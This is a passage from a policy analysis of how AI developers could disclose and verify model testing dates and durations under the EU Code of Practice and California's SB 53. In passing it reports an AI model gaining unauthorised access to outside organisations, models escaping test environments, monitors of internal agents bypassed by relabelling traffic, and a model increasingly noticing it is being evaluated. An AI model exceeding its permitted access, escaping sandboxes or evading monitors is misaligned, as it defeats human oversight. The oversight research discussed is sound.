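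Meta was the most notable company to have declined to sign the Code as of January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which adds that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. The AI Office can ask Meta how long it tested a model, but Meta has never accepted 20 business days as an example of a reasonable testing period.

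### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In *EU AI Act general purpose AI code of practice compliance tools published*, the law firm Bristows calls this interval an informal grace period for signatories.

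Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and documents, access models to evaluate them, and require companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

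The office also has a new tool that lets people who work with AI companies securely report suspected violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This could matter for testing time, because staff know when a company cuts a test short, while a Model Report might not reveal it.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv in an interview for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers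 gave external evaluators, how they dealt with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored models after release.

These questions are closely related to testing time, and an official who asks about access could easily also ask for dates. Euractiv does not mention any question about duration. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

Much of the later activity concerned the Hugging Face attack and a second incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Virkkunen urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

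Virkkunen also said that the AI Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) takes the quotation from a Euronews report, which said the office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient. So voluntary disclosure had given the regulator too little information, as it often gives the public.

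The law's scope is also in dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Similarly, a developer has to produce a Model Report only when it puts a model on the market. If it kept a model in-house for research, it could test the model for any length of time and never report on the testing.

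By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The new questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. The only formal steps in these accounts are requests for information, with no fines, recalls or model evaluations by the office itself.

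Three months is a short time for a small, new regulator. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy groups and several researchers and politicians objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power use, which are the same kind of claim as how long a test lasted.

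Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under draft rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on the Commission's fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Signatories must also keep their evaluation records for ten years. A company that misdescribed its testing could face a fine long after the model had gone out of use.

### Whether the rules delay releases

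A developer that waits four weeks for an outside evaluation loses sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. European governments worry that companies will launch their models elsewhere first.

The best available evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared each with its American release and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

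The study found that companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. It tentatively attributed 56 of 68 such cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

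Most of these delays had little effect on access to the best model. The UK never had to wait for the model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The EU waited once, 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could use the model from the start. The researchers found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that companies had delayed or withheld in either market.

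The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. One of them, John Lidiard, still wanted policymakers to be "calibrated to the risk of regulatory barriers causing delays" (Euronews, 2026).

This finding is only mildly reassuring about the 20-day example. The Act's rules for these models applied for just ten months of the eight years, and the Commission could not enforce them then. The comparison with the United States would also miss the most likely effect of longer testing. A developer that spent four weeks on an outside evaluation would probably delay the launch everywhere, so the comparison would show no European delay.

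Requiring companies to publish evaluation dates would give them less reason to avoid Europe than a minimum testing time would, because it would not lengthen their schedules. The Code's signatories already have to describe their testers' resources to the AI Office, so most of the extra burden would come from making the information public.

### The Code and SB 53 compared

The EU probably requires developers to report testing time but lets them keep it from the public, while California requires a public report that doesn't have to mention testing time. In the table, "implied" means that the text doesn't name the item but can reasonably be read to cover it.

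| Item | EU Code | Who sees it | California's SB 53 | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of testing | Absent, but the AI Office can ask | AI Office, in confidence | Absent | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers them |
| Duration of testing | Implied, for internal and external teams | AI Office, in confidence | At most weakly implied, for large developers' outside evaluators only | The public, if the developer includes it |
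| Checkpoint tested | Weakly implied, through the comparison of scores across versions | AI Office, in confidence | Absent | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers it |
| Released version | Description required | AI Office, in confidence | Release date and basic description required | The public |
| Deadline for the report | Launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Launch | The public |
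| Log of changes to the report | Required, with dates | AI Office, in confidence | Absent | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers it |

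## What a disclosure should contain: dates, duration and the version tested

Neither California's law nor the EU code defines a day of testing, so whoever drafts a disclosure rule has to define it. The definition can change the reported duration a lot. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, nine business days or three days, depending on which events count as its start and end.

### What existing standards ask for

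*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, is the closest existing template for such a disclosure. It lists 28 items for developers to report and gives a point, half a point or nothing for each. The items include the exact version of the model tested and how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, but not the dates of the tests or how long the testers worked.

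The scoring was tried on several existing model reports to check that its wording was clear, and five people graded two recent reports to see whether their grades agreed. The graded report printed as an illustration is stylised, so it does not show how well real system cards score.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and sets out a newer scheme that covers AI tests of every kind. The scheme includes logging each run and recording differences between runs. It leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, because evaluators seldom publish any trace of those commitments and compulsory fields left blank put people off.

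An audit of more than 100,000 published results suggests that developers volunteer little. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the published record lacked at least one setting that a reader would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders had filled in 16.6 per cent of these fields and the developers none. The missing fields are technical settings, not dates, but there is little reason to expect developers to disclose dates more readily without a legal duty.

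The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1 in December 2025 as a standard and checklist, according to *Governance*, a page by Transluce, the research group that chairs the forum. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published a list of the ways it meets the standard. It discloses its access window, the model configurations it had, and how its judgement was likely affected if these were insufficient. This is close to what a disclosure rule needs, but AEF-1 was designed for third-party evaluations, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and developers' own staff do most testing.

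A disclosure form should require dates rather than yes-or-no answers, which can be accurate but unhelpful. The AEF-1 checklist, for example, includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that METR answered "No" in an assessment of Anthropic while one of its evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. The answer was accurate, since talks are not employment. A question such as "Did testing finish before release?" would invite the same kind of answer.

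### One figure per model, or one per tester and risk

A single figure for each model is easy to read and compare, but a developer would naturally quote its longest test. A model could then be labeled "six weeks" because one team spent six weeks testing it on cyberattacks, even if nobody spent more than three days testing it on biological weapons.

It is better for a disclosure to have one line for each combination of tester and risk. Tests of what the model can do and tests of its safeguards should also have separate lines, since the Frontier Model Forum treats them as separate stages and they often use different versions of the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), adds that some evaluations represent a typical user and others a malicious or highly skilled one. Briefly stating which kind of user each test represents would stop readers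 from taking a test of ordinary use as evidence about attackers.

A separate line for each test could make the form very long. Anthropic shared scores on 212 benchmarks with METR for Mythos 5.1, and 212 lines of dates would be of little use. STREAM sensibly lets developers report less about an evaluation if they state that it is not core to their safety assessment. A disclosure rule could require a full line for every test the developer relied on in deciding to release the model, and only a count of the others.

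The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists how flexible report templates should be among its open questions, because evaluations vary so much. Dates are the easiest part to standardise, because even methods as different as a multiple-choice quiz and a two-week attempt to break a model's safeguards have a first run and a last result.

### When testing starts

The date an evaluator first gets access is the easiest starting point to record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists activity logging among the security terms a developer might set for evaluators, and where such logs exist, they already include this date. But an evaluator may get a login on Monday and not run any tests until the following week.

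The date of first access also means little for people with continuous access. A developer's own staff can use a checkpoint as soon as the company saves it. Evaluators embedded in a company for months may have had access before the model existed, and there may soon be more of them. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on all frontier companies to embed evaluators on these terms and asks the evaluators to be open about the nature of their access.

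The date of the first run avoids this problem, but a drafter has to settle which runs count. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the EU that works on measuring AI, advises evaluators to begin with small runs on part of the data and to alternate these with larger ones until the test works. If every run counts, even a trial of five questions begins the testing period, while counting only the final run leaves out the days spent on elicitation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tagging each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. An evaluator who does this can give the dates of both the first trial and the final test with no extra work.

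A drafter could instead count the testing period from the day testers receive the final checkpoint. This date matters most to customers because the public will use that version. However, it may not be clear at the time which checkpoint is final. METR had used the second checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for four days before learning that this checkpoint was final. Counting from this date would also give developers no credit for earlier testing, when they can most easily fix what testers find.

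The start of testing is probably most usefully defined as the day a tester first runs a planned test on any checkpoint of the model. Outside evaluators should give the date they first had access alongside this date. Every line of the disclosure should also name the versions tested, so that readers can see whether the tester ever had the released version.

This definition is a little unfair to evaluators who prepare well. NAAIMES describes preregistration, in which a team documents, reviews and approves its experiments and drafts its report before receiving the model. Such a team might finish in eight days work that would take an unprepared team 15. A developer should be free to add a note about preparation, but should not count preparation time as part of the testing duration.

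### When testing ends, and who has time to read the results

A good end point for the testing period is the day the people deciding on the release receive the tester's last result before launch. The last run is too early for tests that people grade. In one of STREAM's sample texts, expert graders spend two full days on the answers after the model has produced them. The evaluator's published report is too late, since it may come out months after launch. Results that arrive after launch belong under a separate heading for tests still running at release.

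If the form also includes the date of the release decision, readers can then calculate the interpretation period by subtracting the date of the last test result. STREAM measures this period up to deployment, which can hide a serious problem. Suppose a company approves a release on Monday, gets its last test result on Wednesday and launches on Friday. By STREAM's measure it had two days to consider the result, even though the result came two days after the decision.

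Developers may object that they approve a release gradually, over several meetings. The rule could define the release decision as the last approval by a person or committee with the power to stop the launch. If that approval was conditional on a later result, the developer can state the condition and the date someone confirmed the model had met it.

STREAM also calls for developers to describe any notable disagreements over what the results mean. A disclosure should report these alongside the length of the interpretation period, because testers who have reached opposite conclusions may need far longer than the single day that could be plenty if they all agreed.

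### Business days, staff hours or computing time

A rule needs an official unit of duration so that developers' summaries are comparable, even if readers can count calendar days from the dates on a form. Business days are the obvious choice because the EU code uses them in its example of 20 days. The rule should count Monday to Friday, include both the first and last day, and make no adjustment for public holidays, which differ between countries.

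A duration is much less useful without dates. METR (2026) reported "10 business days" of access to Mythos 5.1, but a reader cannot tell from this how close to the launch those days fell.

Staff time indicates how much work went into an evaluation, which dates alone do not. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 assessing how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. That is 57 business days, or about 140 person-days. One person working half-time over the same dates would have worked fewer than 30. Few teams keep exact timesheets, so a rule could accept person-days rounded to the nearest five, or to the nearest ten for larger projects.

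Computing time is a better measure than staff time for automated tests, but disclosing it raises a fair commercial objection. A competitor might be able to estimate the model's size or running costs from the processor hours used on a fixed set of questions. The number of runs reveals much less and is more useful to readers, who can use it to work out how precise a score is. STREAM already includes it in its reporting criteria.

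Developers may also object that publishing the dates would expose their development schedule. It would before a launch, but on launch day competitors can already see what the schedule produced. A series of disclosures might still help them predict how soon after its first round of tests the next model will launch.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests that this drawback is tolerable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Yet Anthropic evidently left in the dates and staffing that Bot Mutiny repeats. Those dates gave away less than a testing calendar would, because the project was not tied to the launch of one model.

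### How to identify the version tested

A disclosure should identify the version tested as well as the model's name. TAIRC's *Version Drift* describes a study in which researchers found substantial differences between the March and June versions of GPT-4, which users knew by the same name. The researchers could compare the answers, but only the developer could say whether the differences came from new training, a changed safety policy or something else in the provider's system.

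The simplest identifier is a version label with the date the developer saved the checkpoint. It reveals almost nothing about how the model works. A date can also cover several models without naming them, as in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which refers throughout to "July 15th models".

Dates need a fixed format. In their sample answer for this item, McCaslin and colleagues identify two checkpoints of an invented model by date and time, to the second. The checkpoint dates are 1/11/2024 and 15/12/2024, and the model's release date is 1/20/2025. The December date puts the day first and the release date puts the month first, so the earlier checkpoint could be from 1 November or 11 January. Writing the month as a word removes the ambiguity.

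A cryptographic hash is more exact. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long with the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, so a developer can publish the hash of a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) without revealing anything about them. A regulator or auditor with later access to the stored weights can compute the hash again and check whether it matches.

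Short files need more care because a competitor could hash guesses until one matched. This could happen with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The developer can prevent this by hashing the prompt m together with a long random number r, so that h = H(r, m), and giving r only to the regulator.

A hash shows whether two files are identical, but not how much they differ. Converting the weights to a less precise format to save money produces a new hash, and so does a month of further training. Models with identical weights can still behave differently. NAAIMES warns that lower precision, software bugs and changes to a provider's settings can degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in the overall results.

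A version is therefore best described by its parts: the weights, the safeguards, the tools the model can use, and the settings under which it runs. The developer can give each part a label or hash and mark which parts match the released system. When OpenAI gave the British institute a version of GPT-5.5 with a configuration problem, such an entry might have exposed the mismatch in time to test again.

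The public will usually need only a version label, a date and a plain statement of whether the tested version is identical to the released one. The hash is mainly for anyone who checks the claim later.

### Changes between the tested and the released version

The disclosure should make clear what the developer changed after testing and whether anyone tested the result.

To earn full marks under STREAM, a developer that did not test the released version of a model must estimate how that version's abilities differ from those of the versions it did test. McCaslin and colleagues accept any reasonable method, including a brief description in words. OpenAI's remark that SecureBio's checkpoints of GPT-5.5 "differ slightly from the deployed model" might just pass, although it is of little use to readers.

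A legal rule could require more with little added burden. The developer would state which parts changed, on what date and why, and would give both versions' scores on at least one shared test hard enough to separate them. It should also give the number of runs. If both versions succeed about a fraction p of the time over n runs each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly √(2p(1−p)/n). With a success rate of 40 per cent and 200 runs per version, this is about 5 percentage points. A developer that reports "no significant difference" after so few runs has not ruled out a gain of several points. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 4,800 runs per version.

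Some changes are dangerous to describe, because details of how a developer has just blocked one way of getting help with a pathogen could help someone find another. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This would work well for safeguards but is harder to justify for dates, which an attacker could not use.

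Any redaction should come with a statement of whether it affects the conclusions, as SecureBio already promises. SecureBio lets developers ask for the removal of confidential business information but does not let them hide poor performance. METR secured a similar right at Anthropic to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them.

### Tests that the developer planned and dropped

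The disclosure needs to list tests that the developer dropped, because a list of only completed tests can look thorough to a reader who does not know what is missing.

Researchers in other sciences register their plans in advance, which makes selective reporting easier to spot. *PREP-Eval v1.0* adapts this practice to AI by having evaluators record a plan before they start, then document and justify each departure from it. A disclosure rule could likewise require a dated plan before the first run and a short note on each test that the developer later dropped, shortened or moved to after the launch.

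The obvious weakness is that developers would learn to plan fewer tests, because a company that registers only the tests it is sure to finish never has to report a dropped one. The rule could reduce this problem by also requiring developers to report any test they ran on their previous model but not on the new one, since they cannot easily shrink that earlier list. For example, Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials when a model does not advance the frontier. Under this rule, it would disclose the omission and give that reason. Having to report an omission would not imply that the testing was careless, and a developer with a good reason could explain it in one line.

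Publishing a list of dropped tests also carries some security risk, because it may show attackers which dangers nobody examined. Where this is a concern, the developer could publish only the number of dropped tests and the broad area of risk, and give the details to the regulator.

### What should trigger a new disclosure

Developers adjust their models constantly, and requiring a new disclosure for every adjustment would make the important disclosures hard to find. Under both California's law and the EU code, whether a new disclosure is required depends on the developer's judgement. The EU's test is more relevant because it is based on the earlier case for safety.

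Some events are easier to identify from outside. A drafter could require a new disclosure when a developer

- replaces the weights in service with weights that it has trained further;
- removes or loosens a safeguard that the earlier disclosure relied on;
- gives the model a new way to act, such as control of a computer;
- opens a limited preview to the general public.

Further training can be trivial, so the first of these would apply to many small updates. The disclosure for a small update should therefore be very short. A developer that ran no new tests could write "no new tests; we rely on the disclosure of 18 March" and add a sentence on why the old results still apply. Google did something similar in May 2025, when it marked three areas of severe harm "N/A" for the revised Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader who follows the references back would see if a company had released five updates in a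 row based on one round of testing.

If the developer finds that a date was wrong, or a test finishes after the launch, it should add a dated entry to the disclosure and leave the original text visible. SecureBio publishes errata to its reports and keeps a time-stamped log of changes to its testing practices, so a small organisation can evidently manage this.

### A completed disclosure

In the following example, the model (Heron 2), the company (Calder Labs) and the evaluators are all invented. "Days to decide" means the number of full business days between the last result and the decision.

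*Heron 2. Released to the public on 18 March 2027 as version 0311, saved on 11 March. The release committee gave its final approval on 16 March.*

| Test and tester | First access | First run | Last result | Business days | Person-days | Runs | Days to decide | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, own staff | – | 10 February | 5 March | 18 | 60 | 2,400 | 6 | 0208, safeguards off |
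| Biological weapons, Tamar Bio | 22 February | 24 February | 12 March | 13 | 22 | 900 | 1 | 0208 until 2 March, then 0301 |
| Cyberattacks, own staff | – | 15 February | 12 March | 20 | 45 | 1,500 | 1 | 0208, then 0301 |
| Loss of control, Orrin Institute | 3 March | 5 March | 15 March | 7 | 14 | 320 | 0 | 0301 |
| Comparison of versions on 200 biology tasks, own staff | – | 12 March | 12 March | 1 | 2 | 400 | 1 | 0301 and 0311 |
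| Jailbreaks, own staff | – | 12 March | 17 March | 4 | 9 | 3,000 | Result came one day after the decision | 0311 |

- *Changes after testing began:* From 8 to 11 March we trained version 0301 further to reduce needless refusals, which produced version 0311. We updated the jailbreak filter on 10 March. Tools and settings did not change. On the same 200 biology tasks, version 0301 scored 41 per cent and version 0311 scored 44 per cent. The standard error of the difference is 5 points.
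- *Dropped tests:* We planned a trial of how much the model helps biology students and dropped it on 26 February, because recruitment would have lasted until late April. The Orrin Institute ran two of its three planned sabotage tests and had no time for the third.
- *Still running at release:* Tamar Bio is repeating its tests on version 0311. We expect the results by 9 April.
- *Withheld:* Details of two jailbreaks that the new filter blocks. The national AI institute has read them and confirms that leaving them out does not affect the conclusions.
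- *Identifier:* We filed the SHA-256 hash of the released weights with the regulator on 11 March.

This form shows that no outside evaluator tested the released version before launch, that the committee had less than a full day to consider the loss-of-control results, and that it approved the release before the jailbreak tests had finished. These facts don't prove that Heron 2 is dangerous, but they give a journalist or a customer specific things to ask Calder about. Even a form this complete can still deceive readers if its entries are false or chosen to mislead.

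Calder could also have described the same facts like this:

> Heron 2 went through several weeks of rigorous testing before release. Our own specialists and leading independent organisations assessed near-final versions of the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. We reviewed all findings before launch, made further improvements to the model, and continue to test it.

Calder could defend every sentence. The tests did last several weeks, counting from the first run by the company's own staff to the last. Version 0301 was near-final. Even the jailbreak results arrived "before launch", though only by one day, and the committee had approved the launch the day before they arrived.

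## How to check a disclosed date, and how a true date can mislead

Calder's press statement about Heron 2 was accurate but misleading. Readers of a disclosure have to check both whether the dates are true and whether they give a fair picture of the testing. Truth is usually easier to check, because people other than the developer often know when a test ran. California also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

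### Four checks, starting with the cheapest

The easiest check is to compare the developer's dates with the evaluator's, which anyone can do once both are published. A difference of a few days may only mean that they counted differently, as OpenAI and METR perhaps did for o3, but a difference of several weeks needs an explanation. Evaluators can also check the developer's dates privately against their own login records and emails, though they need the right to talk about what they find. Apollo Research has some of that right in a pilot that will put six of its staff inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Comparing dates doesn't work for tests by a developer's own staff, because no outsider has a second set.

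The next check is whether the tested checkpoint matches the released one. The public can only compare version labels, but a regulator or auditor can compare hashes if the developer filed one at the time and lets them hash the weights now in service. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file each checkpoint's hash with an auditor before staff use it for anything except safety testing. The filing would prove that the checkpoint existed in exactly that form by the filing date.

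Evaluators who can't see the weights can compare behaviour instead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to develop "statistical model signatures" that show whether the audited model is the deployed one. One way is to give both versions the same prompts many times and compare the answers. Suppose the tested version gives a certain answer 30 per cent of the time and the public version 40 per cent, with 400 answers from each. That gap is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An evaluator that kept the tested version's answers could make this comparison after launch without the developer's help, if its contract allows.

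A mismatch shows that something changed, but the change could be in a filter or system prompt rather than the weights. A match may not last. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change which model handles a request only for some users or at certain times of day.

Any reader can compare the disclosed duration with the number and kind of tests reported. If one run takes h hours and the tester can have c runs going at once, d days allow at most 24dc/h runs. For eight-hour tasks, with 20 running at a time for five days, the limit is 300 runs. A developer that reported 900 such runs in that time must have had more capacity or counted something else as a run. Readers will often have to guess h and c, so this check catches only large errors. The kind of test can be more informative. For example, a trial that needs 40 biology students can't fit into four days unless somebody recruited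 them beforehand.

The last check is to ask for the run logs, which should list each run's start time, end time, checkpoint and test. The public will rarely see them, but an auditor can ask for them under its contract, and the EU's AI Office can ask for a signatory's evaluation records.

Log files can be edited after the fact. A developer can make such edits detectable by hashing each new entry eᵢ together with the previous hash, so that hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ), and sending the latest hash to the regulator every evening. If someone later changes the start date of a test, every hash from that entry onwards changes and no longer matches the regulator's copies. This method can't detect an entry that was false when it was first logged.

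A log can also be incomplete by accident. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring of internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR found the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let it bypass the monitors. A test log could have a similar gap if, say, it recorded only the runs that staff started from the official test suite.

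An auditor should therefore look at how the developer produces its logs as well as what they contain. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows accounting's distinction between an audit, which checks a business's claims against its records, and assurance, which also examines the processes that produce those records. For testing dates, assurance means asking who can edit the log and what happens to it when a run crashes.

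Some facts, such as a manager's instruction to skip a test, are in no log, and only an employee can report them. Interviews help, but *Embedded Assessments* warns that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't see. A confidential way to report to the regulator is better. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers bounties.

### What an outside audit could establish

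*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, covers much more than dates. It argues that publication alone can't justify trust in AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that independent auditors see those details and publish their conclusions. Several contributors work for METR or Apollo Research, which might carry out such audits, so they have some stake in the proposal.

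They propose four levels of assurance. The costs below are their estimates, made "with very high uncertainty". The last column applies each level to a disclosed testing date.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could show about a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Auditors largely take the company's word, so they would catch only a date that clashes with other documents |
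| 2: moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Auditors read samples of the test logs, repeat some internal tests and check that the audited model is the deployed one |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Auditors follow major decisions as they happen and would notice most concealment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections would expose even deliberate, well-funded deception |

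In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable immediately and level 2 by the middle of the year, given investment. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. In their view, every frontier developer should meet level 1, and the leading companies should soon aim for level 2.

Level 2 is the level that matters for testing dates, because it is the lowest at which auditors look at test logs. An auditor who only had to confirm dates could do it for far less than $1 million, and wouldn't have to check every line of the form. If an auditor picks ten lines at random from a form of 40, the chance of picking at least one false line is about 70 per cent if four are false, but only 25 per cent if one is. The sample should therefore always include the tests that counted most in the release decision.

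A company might also refuse to show its logs. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a refusal against the company unless it is adequately justified, as financial auditors do. An auditor checking a date could publish "not verified" next to it.

### True figures that mislead

A form can mislead even if auditors confirm every date on it. The most common problem, which may not be deliberate, is that an evaluator has the model for six weeks but works on it for only one. Staff time usually reveals this. Twelve person-days in a window of 30 business days, for example, is less than one person working half-time. Automated tests need few people, though, so it also helps to ask the evaluator how the runs were spread over the window. If nearly all of them fall in the last week, the evaluator was either idle or preparing during the other five.

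A developer can also test an early checkpoint for a month and the released version for a day, then report a month of testing. Readers can check when the developer saved the released version. If that was close to the last test result, or after it, most of the testing was on an earlier version. How much this matters depends on how much the model changed in between, which can be a lot. *Embedded Assessments* cites research on OpenAI's o3, which found that the rate at which the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one phase of training. Testers who had only a checkpoint from the start of that phase would have badly underestimated the later rate.

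Limited access can make a long window nearly useless. Some evaluators already complain of rate limits, and the sign of these is a run count far below what the number of days would allow. The kind of access matters as well. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels:

- At the lowest, evaluators can query the model and read its answers but get little information about it, which might be enough for a minor update.
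- The middle level adds limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information, and might suit a significant jump in ability.
- The highest gives full access to the internals, including the ability to fine-tune the model, and might suit a step change.

Six weeks of outside testing at the lowest level of access is less impressive than it sounds for a model that its developer advertises as a breakthrough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on site at OpenAI in July and August 2026 but could not query the model they were investigating. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will also be subject to "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,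 had promised.

A developer can postpone the deadline by calling a launch a preview. OpenAI published GPT-5.6's system card on the first day of the preview, but a less open developer could have counted the preview weeks as testing "before release". If customers were using the model for ordinary work before the stated release date, the preview was really a launch. Brundage and colleagues warn of a further problem, "portfolio blindness", in which auditors approve a company's best-known product and miss a riskier version elsewhere, such as a preview build for partners or a model adapted for one customer.

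Finally, a figure that regulators mention may become the figure that everyone reports, as has happened with targets in other industries. The EU code's 20 business days is the obvious candidate. A few disclosures of exactly 20 days would mean little, but a cluster at or just above 20 would suggest that companies were aiming for the figure. Suppose 30 disclosed tests lasted between 17 and 22 days, and 24 of them lasted at least 20. If the tests were independent and equally likely to fall in either half of that range, 24 or more would fall in the longer half less than once in 1,000 times. Tests from one company aren't independent, so the true odds are less extreme. The cluster also wouldn't show that the testing was poor, since a careful company might plan for 20 days because the code suggests it. It would be more worrying if a company spent the same 20 days on a small update and on a new kind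 of model, or if the number of test runs fell each year while the duration stayed the same.

### Whether duration measures quality

Even an accurate duration may be a poor guide to how well a developer tested its model, and automation is making this worse. Hobbhahn (2026) reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude could speed up the code for training a small model by a factor of 3 in May 2025 and 52 in April 2026. This was a coding task, so safety evaluations may not have sped up as much. But some safety work has become faster. For example, Anthropic's Anvil system uses Claude to search for jailbreaks on its own and design better safeguards.

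In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, a paper inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol a small open model with its refusals removed and asked it to make the model safe again while keeping it useful. Over 12 hours, GPT-6.1 Sol trained a series of repaired versions, scoring them on 338 questions as it went. The experiment covered refusals in a small model and excluded biology and medicine, so it was very different from testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Still, GPT-6.1 Sol tested, fixed and retested the model within half a day.

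Studies with people don't speed up in this way, since a two-week task still takes volunteers two weeks.

Suppose a developer runs automated tests for A days and then human studies for H days. If software makes the automated tests s times faster, the total is A/s + H days. With 15 days of automated tests and 5 of human studies, the total starts at 20 days. Making the automated tests ten times faster cuts it to 6.5 days with no loss of testing. But the total stays above 5 days unless the developer shortens or drops the human studies, or runs them alongside the automated tests.

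The objection is therefore right about comparisons between years, because seven days in 2026 could contain more testing than 20 days did in 2024. The objection is much weaker against a form that lists each test separately, because readers can set the automated tests aside and look at the studies that depend on people. A short duration also still rules out some tests, since a developer that tested for four days can't have run a two-week trial.

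Better models may also need longer tests. annawang argues that as models improve, they start to show problems that are harder to find quickly, such as those involving swarms of agents, very long tasks or memory. annawang would therefore start with a minimum wait of 10 calendar days and possibly raise it to 90.

### Whether release is the right deadline

Counting testing time back from the release date makes sense if the danger begins at release. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks harm can come earlier, during training or internal testing.

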